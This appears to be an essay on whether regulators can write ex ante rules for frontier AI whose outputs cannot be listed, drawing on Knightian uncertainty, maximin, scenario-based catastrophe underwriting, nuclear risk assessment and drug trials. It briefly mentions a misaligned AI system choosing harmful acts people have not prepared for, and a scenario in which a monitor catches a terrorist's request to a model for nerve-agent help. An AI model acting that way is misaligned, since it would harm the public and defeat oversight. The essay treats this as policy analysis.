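# Can regulators write rules in advance for AI systems whose outputs cannot be listed?

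## The argument that rules need a list of outcomes

Safety regulation for aircraft, nuclear reactors and medicines relies heavily on prediction. Engineers and scientists work out what can go wrong and how often, and regulators write requirements based on their findings. Frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, are hard to regulate this way. They can write, program, give advice and operate a computer, and nobody can list everything they might produce. Some scholars conclude that governments should not try to regulate such models before harm occurs.

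Lawyers and economists use the term ex ante regulation for requirements that apply before harm occurs, such as licences, design standards, tests before release and duties to manage risk. For example, a law may forbid the sale of a new medicine until its maker has tested it on patients. Ex post regulation imposes legal consequences after harm, such as damages, fines and recalls. If the medicine injures someone, a court may order the maker to pay. Most industries are subject to both. A common argument for ex ante regulation, which *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) attributes to Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski among others, is that rules in advance may prevent an injury, while a lawsuit can only compensate for it.

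### How a model produces an output

Conventional software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. Developers of a generative model instead build a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength, and feed it enormous numbers of examples. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the model learns its tasks from the data rather than from steps written by hand.

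A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The model starts from the user's request (the prompt) and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one token according to those probabilities, and the program adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the text before it. A different early draw changes all the later probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many different texts.

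DO-178C, the aviation industry's standard for airborne software, assumes that the same input gives the same output, so a tester can confirm correct behaviour by repeating the test. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that with sampling, even a fixed model can give different outputs for an identical input. The content of an output can be unexpected, as well as the wording. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) asked an AI assistant to tell them something offensive. It listed offences by other AI systems and got the details wrong.

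Many models now work as agents, whose outputs include actions as well as words. Developers surround the model with software that lets it plan, use tools and act on a computer, and some of the tokens it generates are commands to search a site, delete a file or send a payment.

An output is what a model produces, whether a text, an image, a piece of code or an action taken through a tool. An outcome is the effect of an output in the world, and it depends on who uses the output and where. Suppose a chatbot states a dose of painkiller that is right for a grown man. A man who takes that dose relieves his headache, but a parent who follows the same output and gives the dose to a toddler may poison the child. A kind of harm is a category of bad outcome, such as poisoning by overdose or a break-in to a computer system, and it covers countless particular events that nobody has listed.

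### Howell's case

Bronwyn Howell, who teaches at Victoria University of Wellington and is a fellow of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, has argued in a series of posts and a longer report that regulators are managing generative AI with the wrong tools. In AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), she defines risk as the probability of an outcome multiplied by the size of its effects, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million dollars is a risk of a thousand dollars. She relies on the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot.

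To manage a harm, Howell continues, someone must be able to define it, with a theory of how it arises, detect it, and design an instrument that prevents or reduces it. The instrument must also raise few false alarms, miss few real cases and cost less than the damage it averts. In her reading, the EU's AI Act and the voluntary framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology both follow the processes of ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, which are to identify, analyse and treat risks and then monitor the results.

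Howell argues that this procedure fails at the definition when it is applied to large language models. Developers release the models for other people to use, and even modify, in many applications, and they do not know how or why a model produces a specific output. Howell infers that it is "impossible ex ante to identify all potential harms and probabilities". Developers can identify risks that people have already met, such as biased answers or inaccuracy on particular tasks. But she adds that nobody can analyse or treat unknown risks, or even detect them after the event, which would make it difficult to remedy harm as well as to prevent it.

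Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, accepts that risk management probably suits "good, old-fashioned" symbolic AI, meaning programs that reason by explicit rules. Such programs belong to a long tradition of mathematical and engineering precision. Generative models, she writes, instead tend toward "continuous adaptation and infinite variety rather than constraint and increased precision". AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies*, from spring 2025, uses the softer phrase "near-infinite variety".

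The difficulty comes from where people use the models as well as from the variety of outputs. Firms, markets and public services are themselves hard to predict, and Howell (2024), in *The AI ecosystem is complex and dynamic*, expects the surprises to come from how the models interact with these settings. In an interview, Pethokoukis and Howell (2024), *Regulating AI*, she contrasted AI with medicines. The people who might suffer from a new drug are fairly obviously those who take it, and earlier science and testing indicate which doses are safe, marginal or unsafe. A drug manufacturer also has contracts with the firms that handle its product. An AI developer, however, may build on open-source software from strangers and pass the result to other strangers, without yet knowing everything the model can do.

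Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, finds little sign that lawmakers have considered uncertainty. She counted 767 uses of "risk" in the EU AI Act and 101 in the US executive order on AI of October 2023. The order did not mention uncertainty, and the Act mentioned only legal uncertainty. Word counts cannot show how a law operates, but these fit her complaint that both texts were written as if developers already know what dangers their products pose.

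In *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?*, Howell also argues that a rule aimed at the wrong danger itself causes harm. Her recurring example is the red flag law, the British Locomotives Act of 1865, which required a person with a red flag to walk at least sixty yards ahead of any self-propelled vehicle. Legislators knew about bolting horses and wrote the rule with that danger in mind. According to Howell, the rule sacrificed the benefit of speed to guard against a loss of control that was far more likely with a horse than with an engine, and it left pedestrians unprepared for fast traffic when Parliament repealed it in 1896. She gives no accident figures for this last effect. She concludes that the tools of risk management "presume known consequences and quantifiable risks", and that regulators use them because they worked elsewhere.

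She writes that regulation based on risk management "cannot prevent harm arising from outcomes that cannot be ...", but she does not reject all rules. She prefers rules for particular uses to generic ones and would rely more on redress and insurance. She accepts that blocking a release may be justified when catastrophe is a genuine possibility and "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent, but in most situations she advises waiting for more information.

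Others go further. In an essay for Stanford HAI's *The Digitalist Papers*, the economist John Cochrane rejects "preemptive regulation" outright and trusts free competition to deal with AI's ill effects. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in the Harvard Journal on Legislation, opposes the hundreds of bills that would "future proof" the law against particular technologies, partly because industries tend to capture their regulators.

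One can agree with Howell about the uncertainty without accepting her advice. Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023), in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, found the Act's risk-based approach too limited for systems like ChatGPT. According to Open Future's summary, *Helberger and Diakopoulos on the AI Act and ChatGPT* (2023), their reasons were the scale of these systems and the breadth of their use, which prevent any neat sorting into risky and safe. They wanted a different kind of ex ante duty, modelled on the EU's law for online platforms. Kolt (2024) expects rare, severe and hard-to-predict harms from AI and therefore wants regulation prepared early, since the companies do not bear the losses from harms that spread across society. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024), governments "cannot wait until they have perfect and complete information" because by then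 it may be too late to change course.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, describe the missing list more exactly than Howell does. Regulators assessing a new drug may worry about liver damage. Doctors know what liver damage is and how much harm it does, but not how often the drug causes it at a given dose. For frontier AI, Carpenter and colleagues write, "even the relevant events cannot be fully enumerated". They propose to lengthen the list by having teams write detailed scenarios of catastrophe and insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each.

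### The argument in four lines

Reduced to its logic, the case against rules in advance runs like this:

1. A rule written in advance presupposes a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities.
2. Engineered systems supply such a list.
3. Frontier models do not.
4. So rules written in advance cannot work for frontier models.

Line 4 is stronger than Howell's own position, since she objects to generic risk management and accepts some other rules. But the argument would not count against ex ante regulation as a whole if line 4 were weaker.

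A regulator can write a one-sentence rule before anybody gets hurt, whether or not the possible outcomes can be listed. For example, the pressure-relief valve on a steam boiler must open when the pressure reaches a set value, say 10 bar. An inspector can test this by raising the pressure and watching the gauge and the valve. The valve can fail in only a few ways: it opens late or never, opens too early, leaks, or sticks open. A rule for a chatbot might be that it must never give dangerous advice about medicine doses. People can ask it about any drug, in any language, for a patient of any age and weight, and they can hide the question in a story or a piece of homework. The chatbot can word each answer in many ways. No inspector can read all the possible answers, and the wording alone does not always settle whether an answer is dangerous, as with the painkiller and the toddler.

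The argument depends mostly on premise 1, which is true only if every sort of ex ante rule, including licences, design standards and duties to test, needs a list of outcomes with probabilities. Howell bases her support for it on classical risk management, which she says has to "define and quantify both the probability and occurrence of harm", in a passage quoted in HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI*. IFOW, a British research institute, notes that the AI Act also defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Such definitions show what the drafters set out to manage, but they don't show that no rule could work without the numbers, as the premise requires. The premise also requires a settled answer to what belongs on the list. For the chatbot, that could be every sentence it might write, every patient it might injure, or the single entry "overdose".

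Premise 2, the claim about engineered systems, holds only if the lists are close to complete and the probabilities are available when the regulator writes the rule. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) uses cars as the model case because their regulators draw on long experience of accidents and on engineering that reliably predicts how a design change will affect injuries, neither of which AI has so far. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) stresses that engineers can check deterministic aviation code against strictly defined requirements. But regulators gain experience of car accidents only once the cars are on the road. Carpenter and colleagues observe that medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabularies, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that make drug injuries countable. If early rules came before the lists, or helped to create them, premise 2 describes a mature industry and is little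 guide to how a young one has to begin.

Premise 3 holds only if no list exists for frontier models at the level of detail premise 1 requires, and if testing and experience cannot supply one in time. There is good evidence that models have abilities and uses that their developers do not foresee. Ganguli and colleagues describe how players of the game AI Dungeon steered it onto any topic they liked, even though its model, OpenAI's GPT-3, had been further trained for fantasy role-play. The same researchers gave language models descriptions of criminal defendants and asked them to predict who would reoffend. The largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, an algorithm that produces risk scores for defendants, and it showed a similar racial bias. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) adds that general-purpose systems are hard to evaluate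 reliably because they have no specific task to test against. This evidence concerns abilities, outputs and uses. If a rule needs a list of kinds of harm, premise 3 must hold for those too.

The conclusion depends on what "work" means. If a rule works only when it prevents every harm, including those that nobody foresaw, line 4 follows almost directly from Howell's point about unknowable outcomes, but few rules for boilers or aircraft would meet that standard. If a rule works when it makes harm rarer or less severe, line 4 follows only if a regulator who cannot list the chatbot's answers can do nothing in advance to make overdoses less likely.

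## Risk, uncertainty and outcomes nobody has thought of

Howell borrows the distinction between risk and uncertainty from Frank Knight, but her complaint covers two gaps in knowledge. A developer may know that a chatbot can misstate a dose of medicine without knowing how often it does so. The developer may also have missed some other danger. Testers can estimate how often the chatbot misstates doses by asking it thousands of questions and counting the mistakes, but they cannot count instances of a danger they haven't thought of.

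Under risk, in Knight's sense, people know the possible outcomes and know or can measure the probability of each. Under Knightian uncertainty, they know the possible outcomes but not the probabilities. Under unawareness, there are possible outcomes that nobody has thought of. Some writers call unawareness "ignorance", "radical uncertainty" or "deep ambiguity", and many use "uncertainty" for everything that is not risk. For example, Fry (2025) argues in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that some AI technologies present "deep uncertainties", in which nobody can calculate either the probability or the impact of a bad outcome.

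### Knight and Keynes

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) wanted to explain why firms make profits. If business people knew the probability of every loss, they could pool many ventures and treat the losses as a regular cost, like rent. Competition would then remove the profit. Knight concluded that profit comes from uncertainty that nobody can measure.

Knight sorted probabilities by the evidence behind them. Anyone can work out that a fair die has a one-in-six chance of landing on four, without throwing it. An insurer cannot deduce the chance of a house fire, but can estimate it by counting fires among many similar houses. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because the decision is too unlike any other for past cases to help. The manufacturer still forms an opinion and may express it as a fraction, but in Knight's view that fraction does not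 measure an objective probability.

Knight admitted that the boundary between risk and uncertainty is a matter of degree. Even houses are never exactly alike, and no decision is wholly unique, so one can always form a group of cases by using a looser standard of similarity. Whether a new AI model presents risk or uncertainty therefore depends partly on which earlier technologies count as similar to it.

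John Maynard Keynes argued in the same year that some probabilities cannot even be ranked. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, he thought, there might be no correct answer to whether rain is more likely than not, and the decision to take an umbrella would then be arbitrary. In 1937 he gave more serious examples of things nobody could calculate, including the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years later.

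### Three urns

In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg illustrated the difference between risk and Knightian uncertainty with two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. The counted urn has 50 of each colour, but the player isn't told the mix in the uncounted urn. The player wins a dollar for correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn at random.

Most people do not mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the counted urn. No set of probabilities justifies this. Someone who would rather bet on red from the counted urn must think red has less than an even chance in the uncounted one. The same person would also rather bet on black from the counted urn, so must think black has less than an even chance too. But every ball is red or black, so the two chances must add up to one. People evidently treat an unknown probability differently from a known one, although the experiment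 does not show whether they should.

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to allow a draw that brings the public $100 if the ball is black and costs it $60 if the ball is red. For the counted urn, the regulator can calculate the expected value by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results. This gives 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $60 = $20, so the draw is worth allowing. Over a thousand draws the public can expect to gain about $20,000, though any single draw may lose $60. Expected value is a less suitable guide when one loss could be ruinous, and Knight made an exception for decisions on which a person's whole fortune or life depends. Much safety regulation tries to make risks as calculable as those of the counted urn. Drug trials count side effects, and EU meat inspectors, as Fry describes, look for particular bacteria such as salmonella.

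For the uncounted urn, let p be the share of red balls. The expected value of the draw is $100 − $160p, which ranges from a gain of $100 to a loss of $60. The draw is worth allowing if p is below 62.5%, but nobody knows whether p is above or below that point. The regulator can still use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. Allowing the draw could lose $60 and banning it loses nothing, so the regulator bans it. Maximin requires a list of outcomes but no probabilities.

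A third urn illustrates unawareness. Its label lists red and black balls, but nobody has looked inside. A player reaches in and a wasp stings her. The regulator could not have calculated an expected value beforehand, because nobody had assigned a probability or a loss to a wasp sting. Maximin would also have failed, because the worst outcome on the label was a loss of $60, and the urn might contain something much worse than that or a wasp. The regulator could ban draws from every unexamined urn, but a ban may also have effects that nobody foresaw, such as preventing someone from finding a cure for a disease in one of them.

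Knight mentioned outcomes nobody has thought of only in passing. After listing the ways people differ in foresight, he added "occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement.

### When maximin makes sense

Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman, following the statistician Leonard Savage, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. For example, someone who drives because flying seems dangerous reveals something about the odds they have in mind. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the law professor Cass Sunstein (2024) accepts this and adds that one could also infer probabilities from the behaviour of his two Labradors. But when a dog runs from a strange noise, we learn that the dog is afraid, not how dangerous the noise is. Sunstein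 also repeats the social theorist Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who, if pressed, could state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though nobody would act on the figure.

Sunstein thinks Knightian uncertainty is real but "pretty rare" in regulation. Food poisoning, workplace accidents and air pollution recur often enough for regulators to count them. Where regulators cannot count, they can often estimate a range, for example that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1% and 5%. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty, and the range may be enough for a decision. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator should adopt it. The decision about the uncounted urn becomes just as easy if someone establishes that it has at most 60 red balls, because the expected value of the draw is then at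 least $4.

Without useful limits, the choice is harder. A regulator could wait for more information, but people can die in the meantime, as in a pandemic, and without that information it is hard to calculate the harm from waiting. A regulator could also treat all the possibilities as equally likely, but Sunstein rejects this as arbitrary. Knight had similarly argued that we give heads and tails equal chances because we know that nothing favours either side of the coin, and that merely being unaware of a reason to favour one side would not be enough.

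The best-known defence of maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it to choose principles of justice. He thought it suited people who cannot assign probabilities, who care little about gaining more than they can guarantee, and whose other options include outcomes they could hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle for problems such as climate change, adding that the threat must be realistic.

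Economists objected that maximin makes sense only for people with an infinite aversion to risk. Someone who refuses a 99.9999% chance of great wealth because of a tiny chance of disaster does seem absurdly cautious. Sunstein replies that the example includes probabilities, which are unknown under Knightian uncertainty. The refusal looks absurd only because we know that the chance of disaster is tiny.

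Sunstein is more troubled by the condition that choosers care little for the gains they give up. Eliminating the worst case usually requires large sacrifices. To rule out the worst pandemics, governments might have to keep people at home indefinitely, and to rule out the worst outcomes of AI, they would have to give up large gains in money, health and safety. A society that faced many possible catastrophes of unknown probability might spend everything on preventing one of them and have nothing left for a lesser hazard with a 90% chance of causing serious harm. He had already argued in *Maximin* (2020) that the rule is generally a bad idea for regulators because it is likely to reduce well-being.

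Sunstein would instead have the regulator roughly compare how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes with how much society would give up to avoid it. Suppose that a new technology could bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million, with unknown probabilities. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, requires a ban, but Sunstein would be inclined to allow the technology if a $10 million loss is tolerable. He finds maximin most defensible when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and society would give up relatively little to avoid the worst case. When the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting would be imprudent, he considers strong protective measures reasonable for both AI and pandemics. Howell allows for much the same exception.

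A regulator who makes this comparison must know roughly what the best and worst outcomes are. Sunstein limits his argument to cases in which people can identify the outcomes, so it helps when the probabilities are unknown but not when nobody has thought of one of the outcomes.

### Events that someone can describe

Carpenter and colleagues start from unawareness and draw on a standard textbook by the mathematician Patrick Billingsley, in which a probability measure assigns numbers to events that do not overlap and that somebody can describe. For example, the probability of "an overdose or a break-in" is the sum of the two probabilities if no incident counts as both. An analyst who cannot describe an event cannot tell whether it overlaps with another, or whether an incident belongs to it. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that some theorists, such as Bruno de Finetti, do not accept the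 textbook formulation.

This requires less than a complete list. A statistician can estimate the probability that a dart lands in the left half of a board without listing the infinitely many points it might hit, because "the left half" is a clear description. Descriptions of AI catastrophes can be broad too. Carpenter and colleagues give four examples: disruption of critical infrastructure, compromise of energy systems, biological risks and military escalation. They expect each to follow its own pattern of losses, which nobody yet knows.

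One model divides catastrophic events into those nobody has imagined, which are known to "God alone", those that have been imagined but have not happened, and those that have been observed. An event can move only towards observation, because the model assumes that nobody forgets anything. Given unlimited time, every event with a positive probability would be observed, but regulators need to decide sooner. Deliberate speculation moves events into the imagined class faster. It also counteracts what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst disaster on record is the worst that can happen.

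To estimate losses, Carpenter and colleagues begin with a model from insurance called the compound Poisson process. Catastrophes of a given kind happen at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and the chance of another one does not depend on how long ago the last one was. Each causes a loss Z, which varies in size around an average of ξ. If N catastrophes happen in t years, the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

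and its expected value is λ × ξ × t. The expected losses from different kinds of catastrophe can simply be added together. In a fuller version, the model also includes gradual changes in risk, but the method deliberately ignores those and concentrates on sudden losses.

Carpenter and colleagues compare an analyst who speculates with one who relies mostly on the record and notices only a fraction π of the imagined losses. The second analyst underestimates the expected annual loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. Neither analyst can include losses from events that nobody has imagined.

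### A list that accounts for a sixth of the losses

Suppose that one of the events on a regulator's list happens every fifty years on average and costs $1 billion. The expected loss from listed events is $1 billion ÷ 50, or $20 million a year. Suppose also that a kind of event nobody has listed happens once every thousand years on average and costs $100 billion. It adds $100 billion ÷ 1,000, or $100 million a year. The true expected loss is $120 million a year, and the list accounts for only a sixth of it.

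Even with perfect records, a regulator probably would not discover the mistake within fifty years. In this model, the probability that no event of a given kind happens in t years is e^(−λt). For the unlisted kind over fifty years, that is e^(−0.05), or about 95%.

The missing entry could lead to the wrong decision. Suppose a rule costs $50 million a year and halves the losses from every kind of event. Based on the list, the rule would save only $10 million a year and seem a waste of money, but it would actually save $60 million, which is more than it costs.

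Now suppose someone thinks of the missing event and describes it well enough for experts to study. They agree that it would cost about $100 billion, but can only say that its rate is between 0.0001 and 0.01 a year, so the expected loss is between $10 million and $1 billion a year. The regulator has moved from unawareness to bounded uncertainty, and can work out how often the event must happen to justify the rule. The rule breaks even when total losses are $100 million a year. The listed events contribute $20 million, so the new one must contribute $80 million, which means a rate of 0.0008 a year, or once in 1,250 years. The experts would find it hard to judge whether the true rate is above or below that figure, but they would at least know what evidence to look for.

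### Scenario writers and underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues want scenario writers and underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurance, to work in repeated rounds. An agency, which could be an insurer, a charity or part of government, writes a story about one catastrophe and sends it to the underwriters. It then combines their estimates with those for events that have already happened, publishes the result and starts another story.

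In one sample story, a terrorist uses an AI model to help design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. The story includes the number of trains and passengers so that underwriters can estimate the damage. It also includes a possible intervention, in which a monitoring system catches the terrorist's request to the model and security agencies could then check laboratories or warn the transit system.

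The writers and underwriters work separately so that the underwriters are free to judge even a terrifying story very improbable. The method can therefore moderate alarm as well as complacency, but only if the underwriters stay calm. Carpenter and colleagues also model a group that badly overestimates a catastrophe and so causes a regulator to delay or prohibit AI needlessly.

Carpenter and colleagues use the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act as a precedent. Under the Act, insurers must estimate their losses from imaginary attacks. For 2024, the government described a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta that scatters radioactive caesium over part of the city. It specified the time of day and the wind direction, and asked for the likely cost of property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack had happened, so the exercise shows that insurers can estimate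 the cost of an event without having seen one. Carpenter and colleagues need estimates of both cost and frequency, but the government told insurers to assume that the bomb had gone off and asked mainly for losses. The exercise is therefore weaker evidence that underwriters can estimate how often an unprecedented event will happen.

Their mathematical case for speculation also depends heavily on its assumptions. They measure the other analyst's error against the speculating analyst's estimate rather than against the truth, and they assume that the other analyst cannot produce a better estimate of the imagined losses. They recognise that nobody can check an estimated loss against a catastrophe that has not happened, but when they add errors to the model, they assume that overestimates and underestimates balance out. This would not hold for a group of underwriters who all share the same fear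 or blind spot.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Writers may keep returning to familiar dangers, and one attack may make another more likely, though the simple model assumes otherwise. Criminals could learn from published stories, and a misaligned AI system could choose harmful acts that people have not prepared for, so some stories might have to stay secret. Speculation may also make analysts overconfident about what is left. They cannot tell from the stories alone how many catastrophes remain unimagined.

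### The probability of "something else"

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, can object that unawareness needs no special treatment. The regulator can add an entry called "something else" to the list and give it a probability, so that the list covers every possibility and the probabilities add up to one. A regulator that refuses to choose a number still has to decide how much to spend on unlisted dangers, and if it spends nothing, it is acting as if they were negligible.

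The Bayesians are right that this satisfies the rules of probability, but the number is not much help in deciding on a rule. Even if the regulator in the worked example guessed the correct rate for "something else", 0.001 a year, it would have to multiply that rate by a cost to find the expected loss, and nobody can estimate the cost of an event that nobody has described. The decision would depend almost entirely on a cost that the regulator had made up. If the cost is $1 billion, the entry adds only $1 million a year and the $50 million rule is still a waste. If it is $100 billion, the rule is worthwhile. If it is $10 trillion, the entry adds $10 billion a year, and even a rule that cost a hundred times as much would pay for itself.

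Even if a regulator knew how large the losses from an unforeseen outcome would be, it could not estimate how much a rule would reduce them, because that depends on how the harm comes about. A thicker wall may stop a boiler from bursting, but it will not protect workers from fumes.

New evidence is also hard to use, because Bayesians update a probability by asking how likely the evidence would be if a given explanation were true. A security expert can roughly estimate how likely a burst of failed passwords is if someone is trying to break into a computer, but not how likely it is if the cause is something nobody has thought of.

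A regulator can still estimate the probability of a surprise from past records. Knight observed that although a business decision may be unique, people judge a manager by how well the manager's earlier predictions turned out in all sorts of situations. A regulator could similarly collect old lists of hazards and count the accidents that were not on them. Engineers have been listing what can go wrong with reactors and aircraft for decades, and there have been enough accidents to compare with the lists. If 5 out of 50 accidents had causes that nobody had listed, one in ten would be a reasonable first guess at the probability that the next accident will too. That would help the regulator decide how far to trust a list, but not predict how bad the next surprise will be. The estimate is also reliable only if a new technology surprises people about as often as the old ones did.

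## How engineered systems are made calculable

Premise 2 of the argument against rules in advance is that engineered systems come with a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. Insurers can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting past fires. Reactor engineers in the early 1970s could not do the same for accidents that melt fuel, because American water-cooled power reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without melting any. So the engineers broke such an accident down into smaller failures that happen often, such as a pump not starting, and calculated the probability of the accident from those.

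### From a failed pump to a melted core

Engineers call this method probabilistic risk assessment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, sets out the steps in a 2016 fact sheet, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. Analysts choose an outcome to prevent, usually damage to the reactor core. They list the initiating events that could lead to it, such as a burst cooling pipe, and estimate how often each happens. For each event they draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system works or fails, so that every path through the tree is a possible sequence of events. To estimate how likely a safety system is to fail, they draw a fault tree, which starts from the failure and works backwards to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it.

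The frequency of a sequence is the frequency of its initiating event multiplied by the probability of each failure along the path. Adding the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage gives the core damage frequency.

Suppose a cooling pipe bursts once every 100 years, and two emergency pumps are then supposed to start. Either pump can cool the core alone, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. The top event in the fault tree, "no emergency cooling", happens only if both pumps fail. If the failures are independent, the probability is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. A burst pipe would then damage the core once in 100 million years.

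Now suppose that both pumps get their electricity from one switchboard, which fails once in 10,000 demands, and that the analyst left it out. The emergency cooling fails if both pumps break or the switchboard does, so the probability of failure is about 0.000001 + 0.0001, or roughly one in 10,000. Core damage is therefore about a hundred times as frequent as the analyst calculated. Making each pump ten times as reliable would hardly help, because it would reduce the chance of both breaking to one in 100 million but leave the chance of a switchboard failure unchanged.

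Analysts know about this problem and search for shared causes, but they cannot tell from the arithmetic whether they have found them all. A missing branch makes the plant look safer without making the answer look less precise.

### The reactor study of 1975

Regulators wrote rules for nuclear plants before these calculations were made. They required the designer of each plant to show that it could withstand a set of design-basis accidents, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe, even if one safety component also failed. Engineers chose the accidents by judgement and did not need to know their probabilities. About 50 large commercial reactors were operating under such rules when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), known as WASH-1400, estimated how likely they were to melt down.

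Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the Reactor Safety Study, which took 60 people three years. They screened thousands of accident paths and estimated that a core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years. For 100 reactors, that meant a one in 200 chance of a meltdown each year. To estimate deaths, they examined 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population. They predicted that most meltdowns would kill nobody, and that an accident killing 1,000 people at one of 100 reactors was about as likely as a meteorite killing that many in an American town.

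Rasmussen's team admitted there was "no way of proving" that they had considered every sequence, but they gave a physical reason for thinking they had missed nothing important. A large amount of radioactivity can escape only if the fuel melts, and physicists know what makes fuel melt. The analysts could therefore start from melted fuel and work backwards, instead of trying to imagine everything that might go wrong in a power station.

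After critics attacked the numbers, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead a review. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", according to the Commission's history, *The Reactor Safety Study*. They also objected to the "soothing tones" of a summary that left out how uncertain the estimates were. The Commission disowned the summary and told its staff to be careful with the method.

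### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators set a target and ask the manufacturer to show that the design meets it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites 1988 guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to reach that total.

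European guidance on the equivalent rule explains where the number came from. Past records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with faults in the aircraft's systems causing roughly a tenth of such accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one accident from system faults per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided by 100, which gave a limit of one per billion hours for each failure. The guidance describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary, so the limit depends on a guess about how many such failures there are.

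For hardware, a manufacturer can meet the target by duplicating devices. If three devices each fail once in 1,000 hours, and their failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Software, by contrast, does not wear out. A program fails in situations that its programmers handled wrongly, so three copies of it will fail together.

Testing the software instead would take far too long, as Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The formula for a period without catastrophes, e^(−λt), also gives the probability that a program runs for t hours without failing, where λ is its hourly failure rate. Suppose a tester wants at most a 5% chance of passing a program that fails once in a billion hours. The test must run without a failure until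 e^(−λt) falls to 0.05, which takes about three billion hours, or 340,000 years. With 1,000 computers running at once, it would still take 340 years. If the program fails and the programmers correct it, the test has to start again.

Butler and Finelli also considered shortcuts, such as having several teams write the program separately so that the other versions can outvote one that is wrong. The calculation works only if the versions fail independently, and nobody can confirm independence at such low failure rates without an equally long test. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification, and found that the programs failed together much more often than independence would predict. Engineers have no equivalent of a wall between two pumps that would stop two programmers from misunderstanding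 a problem in the same way.

Aviation regulators do not ask for a failure rate for software, so the safety calculation for a modern airliner has no figure for some of the parts whose failure would be most dangerous. The DO-178C standard instead requires more thorough design, review and testing for programs whose failure would be more serious.

### What a drug trial can count

Drug regulators rely on counts from clinical trials, in which researchers give the drug to some patients and a placebo or an older treatment to others, and compare what happens to them. If 20 of 1,000 patients on the drug develop liver problems and 5 of 1,000 on the placebo do, the drug appears to cause about 15 cases per 1,000 patients. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that a medicine could in theory go wrong in endless ways, but that regulators usually know where to look for most of the danger.

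Trials also have limits, for the same mathematical reason as software tests. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, there is a 5% chance that a trial of 3,000 patients will include no case of it. If it affects one in 100,000, the trial will probably miss it. Regulators therefore ask companies to keep studying a drug after it goes on sale, but companies often don't finish these studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had completed only 26 of the 85 promised follow-up studies.

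A trial has one advantage over a fault tree, which contains only what the analyst puts in it. The researchers record every illness among the patients, including those nobody expected, so a trial can add a new entry to the list.

Requiring evidence of safety can prevent even a harm that nobody has listed. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she found the evidence of its safety inadequate. She later became concerned about reports of nerve damage. Doctors in Germany and Australia did not report that the drug caused severe birth defects until the end of 1961. Kelsey's refusal spared most American families from a danger she had not identified when she first turned the application down.

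### Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 737 MAX

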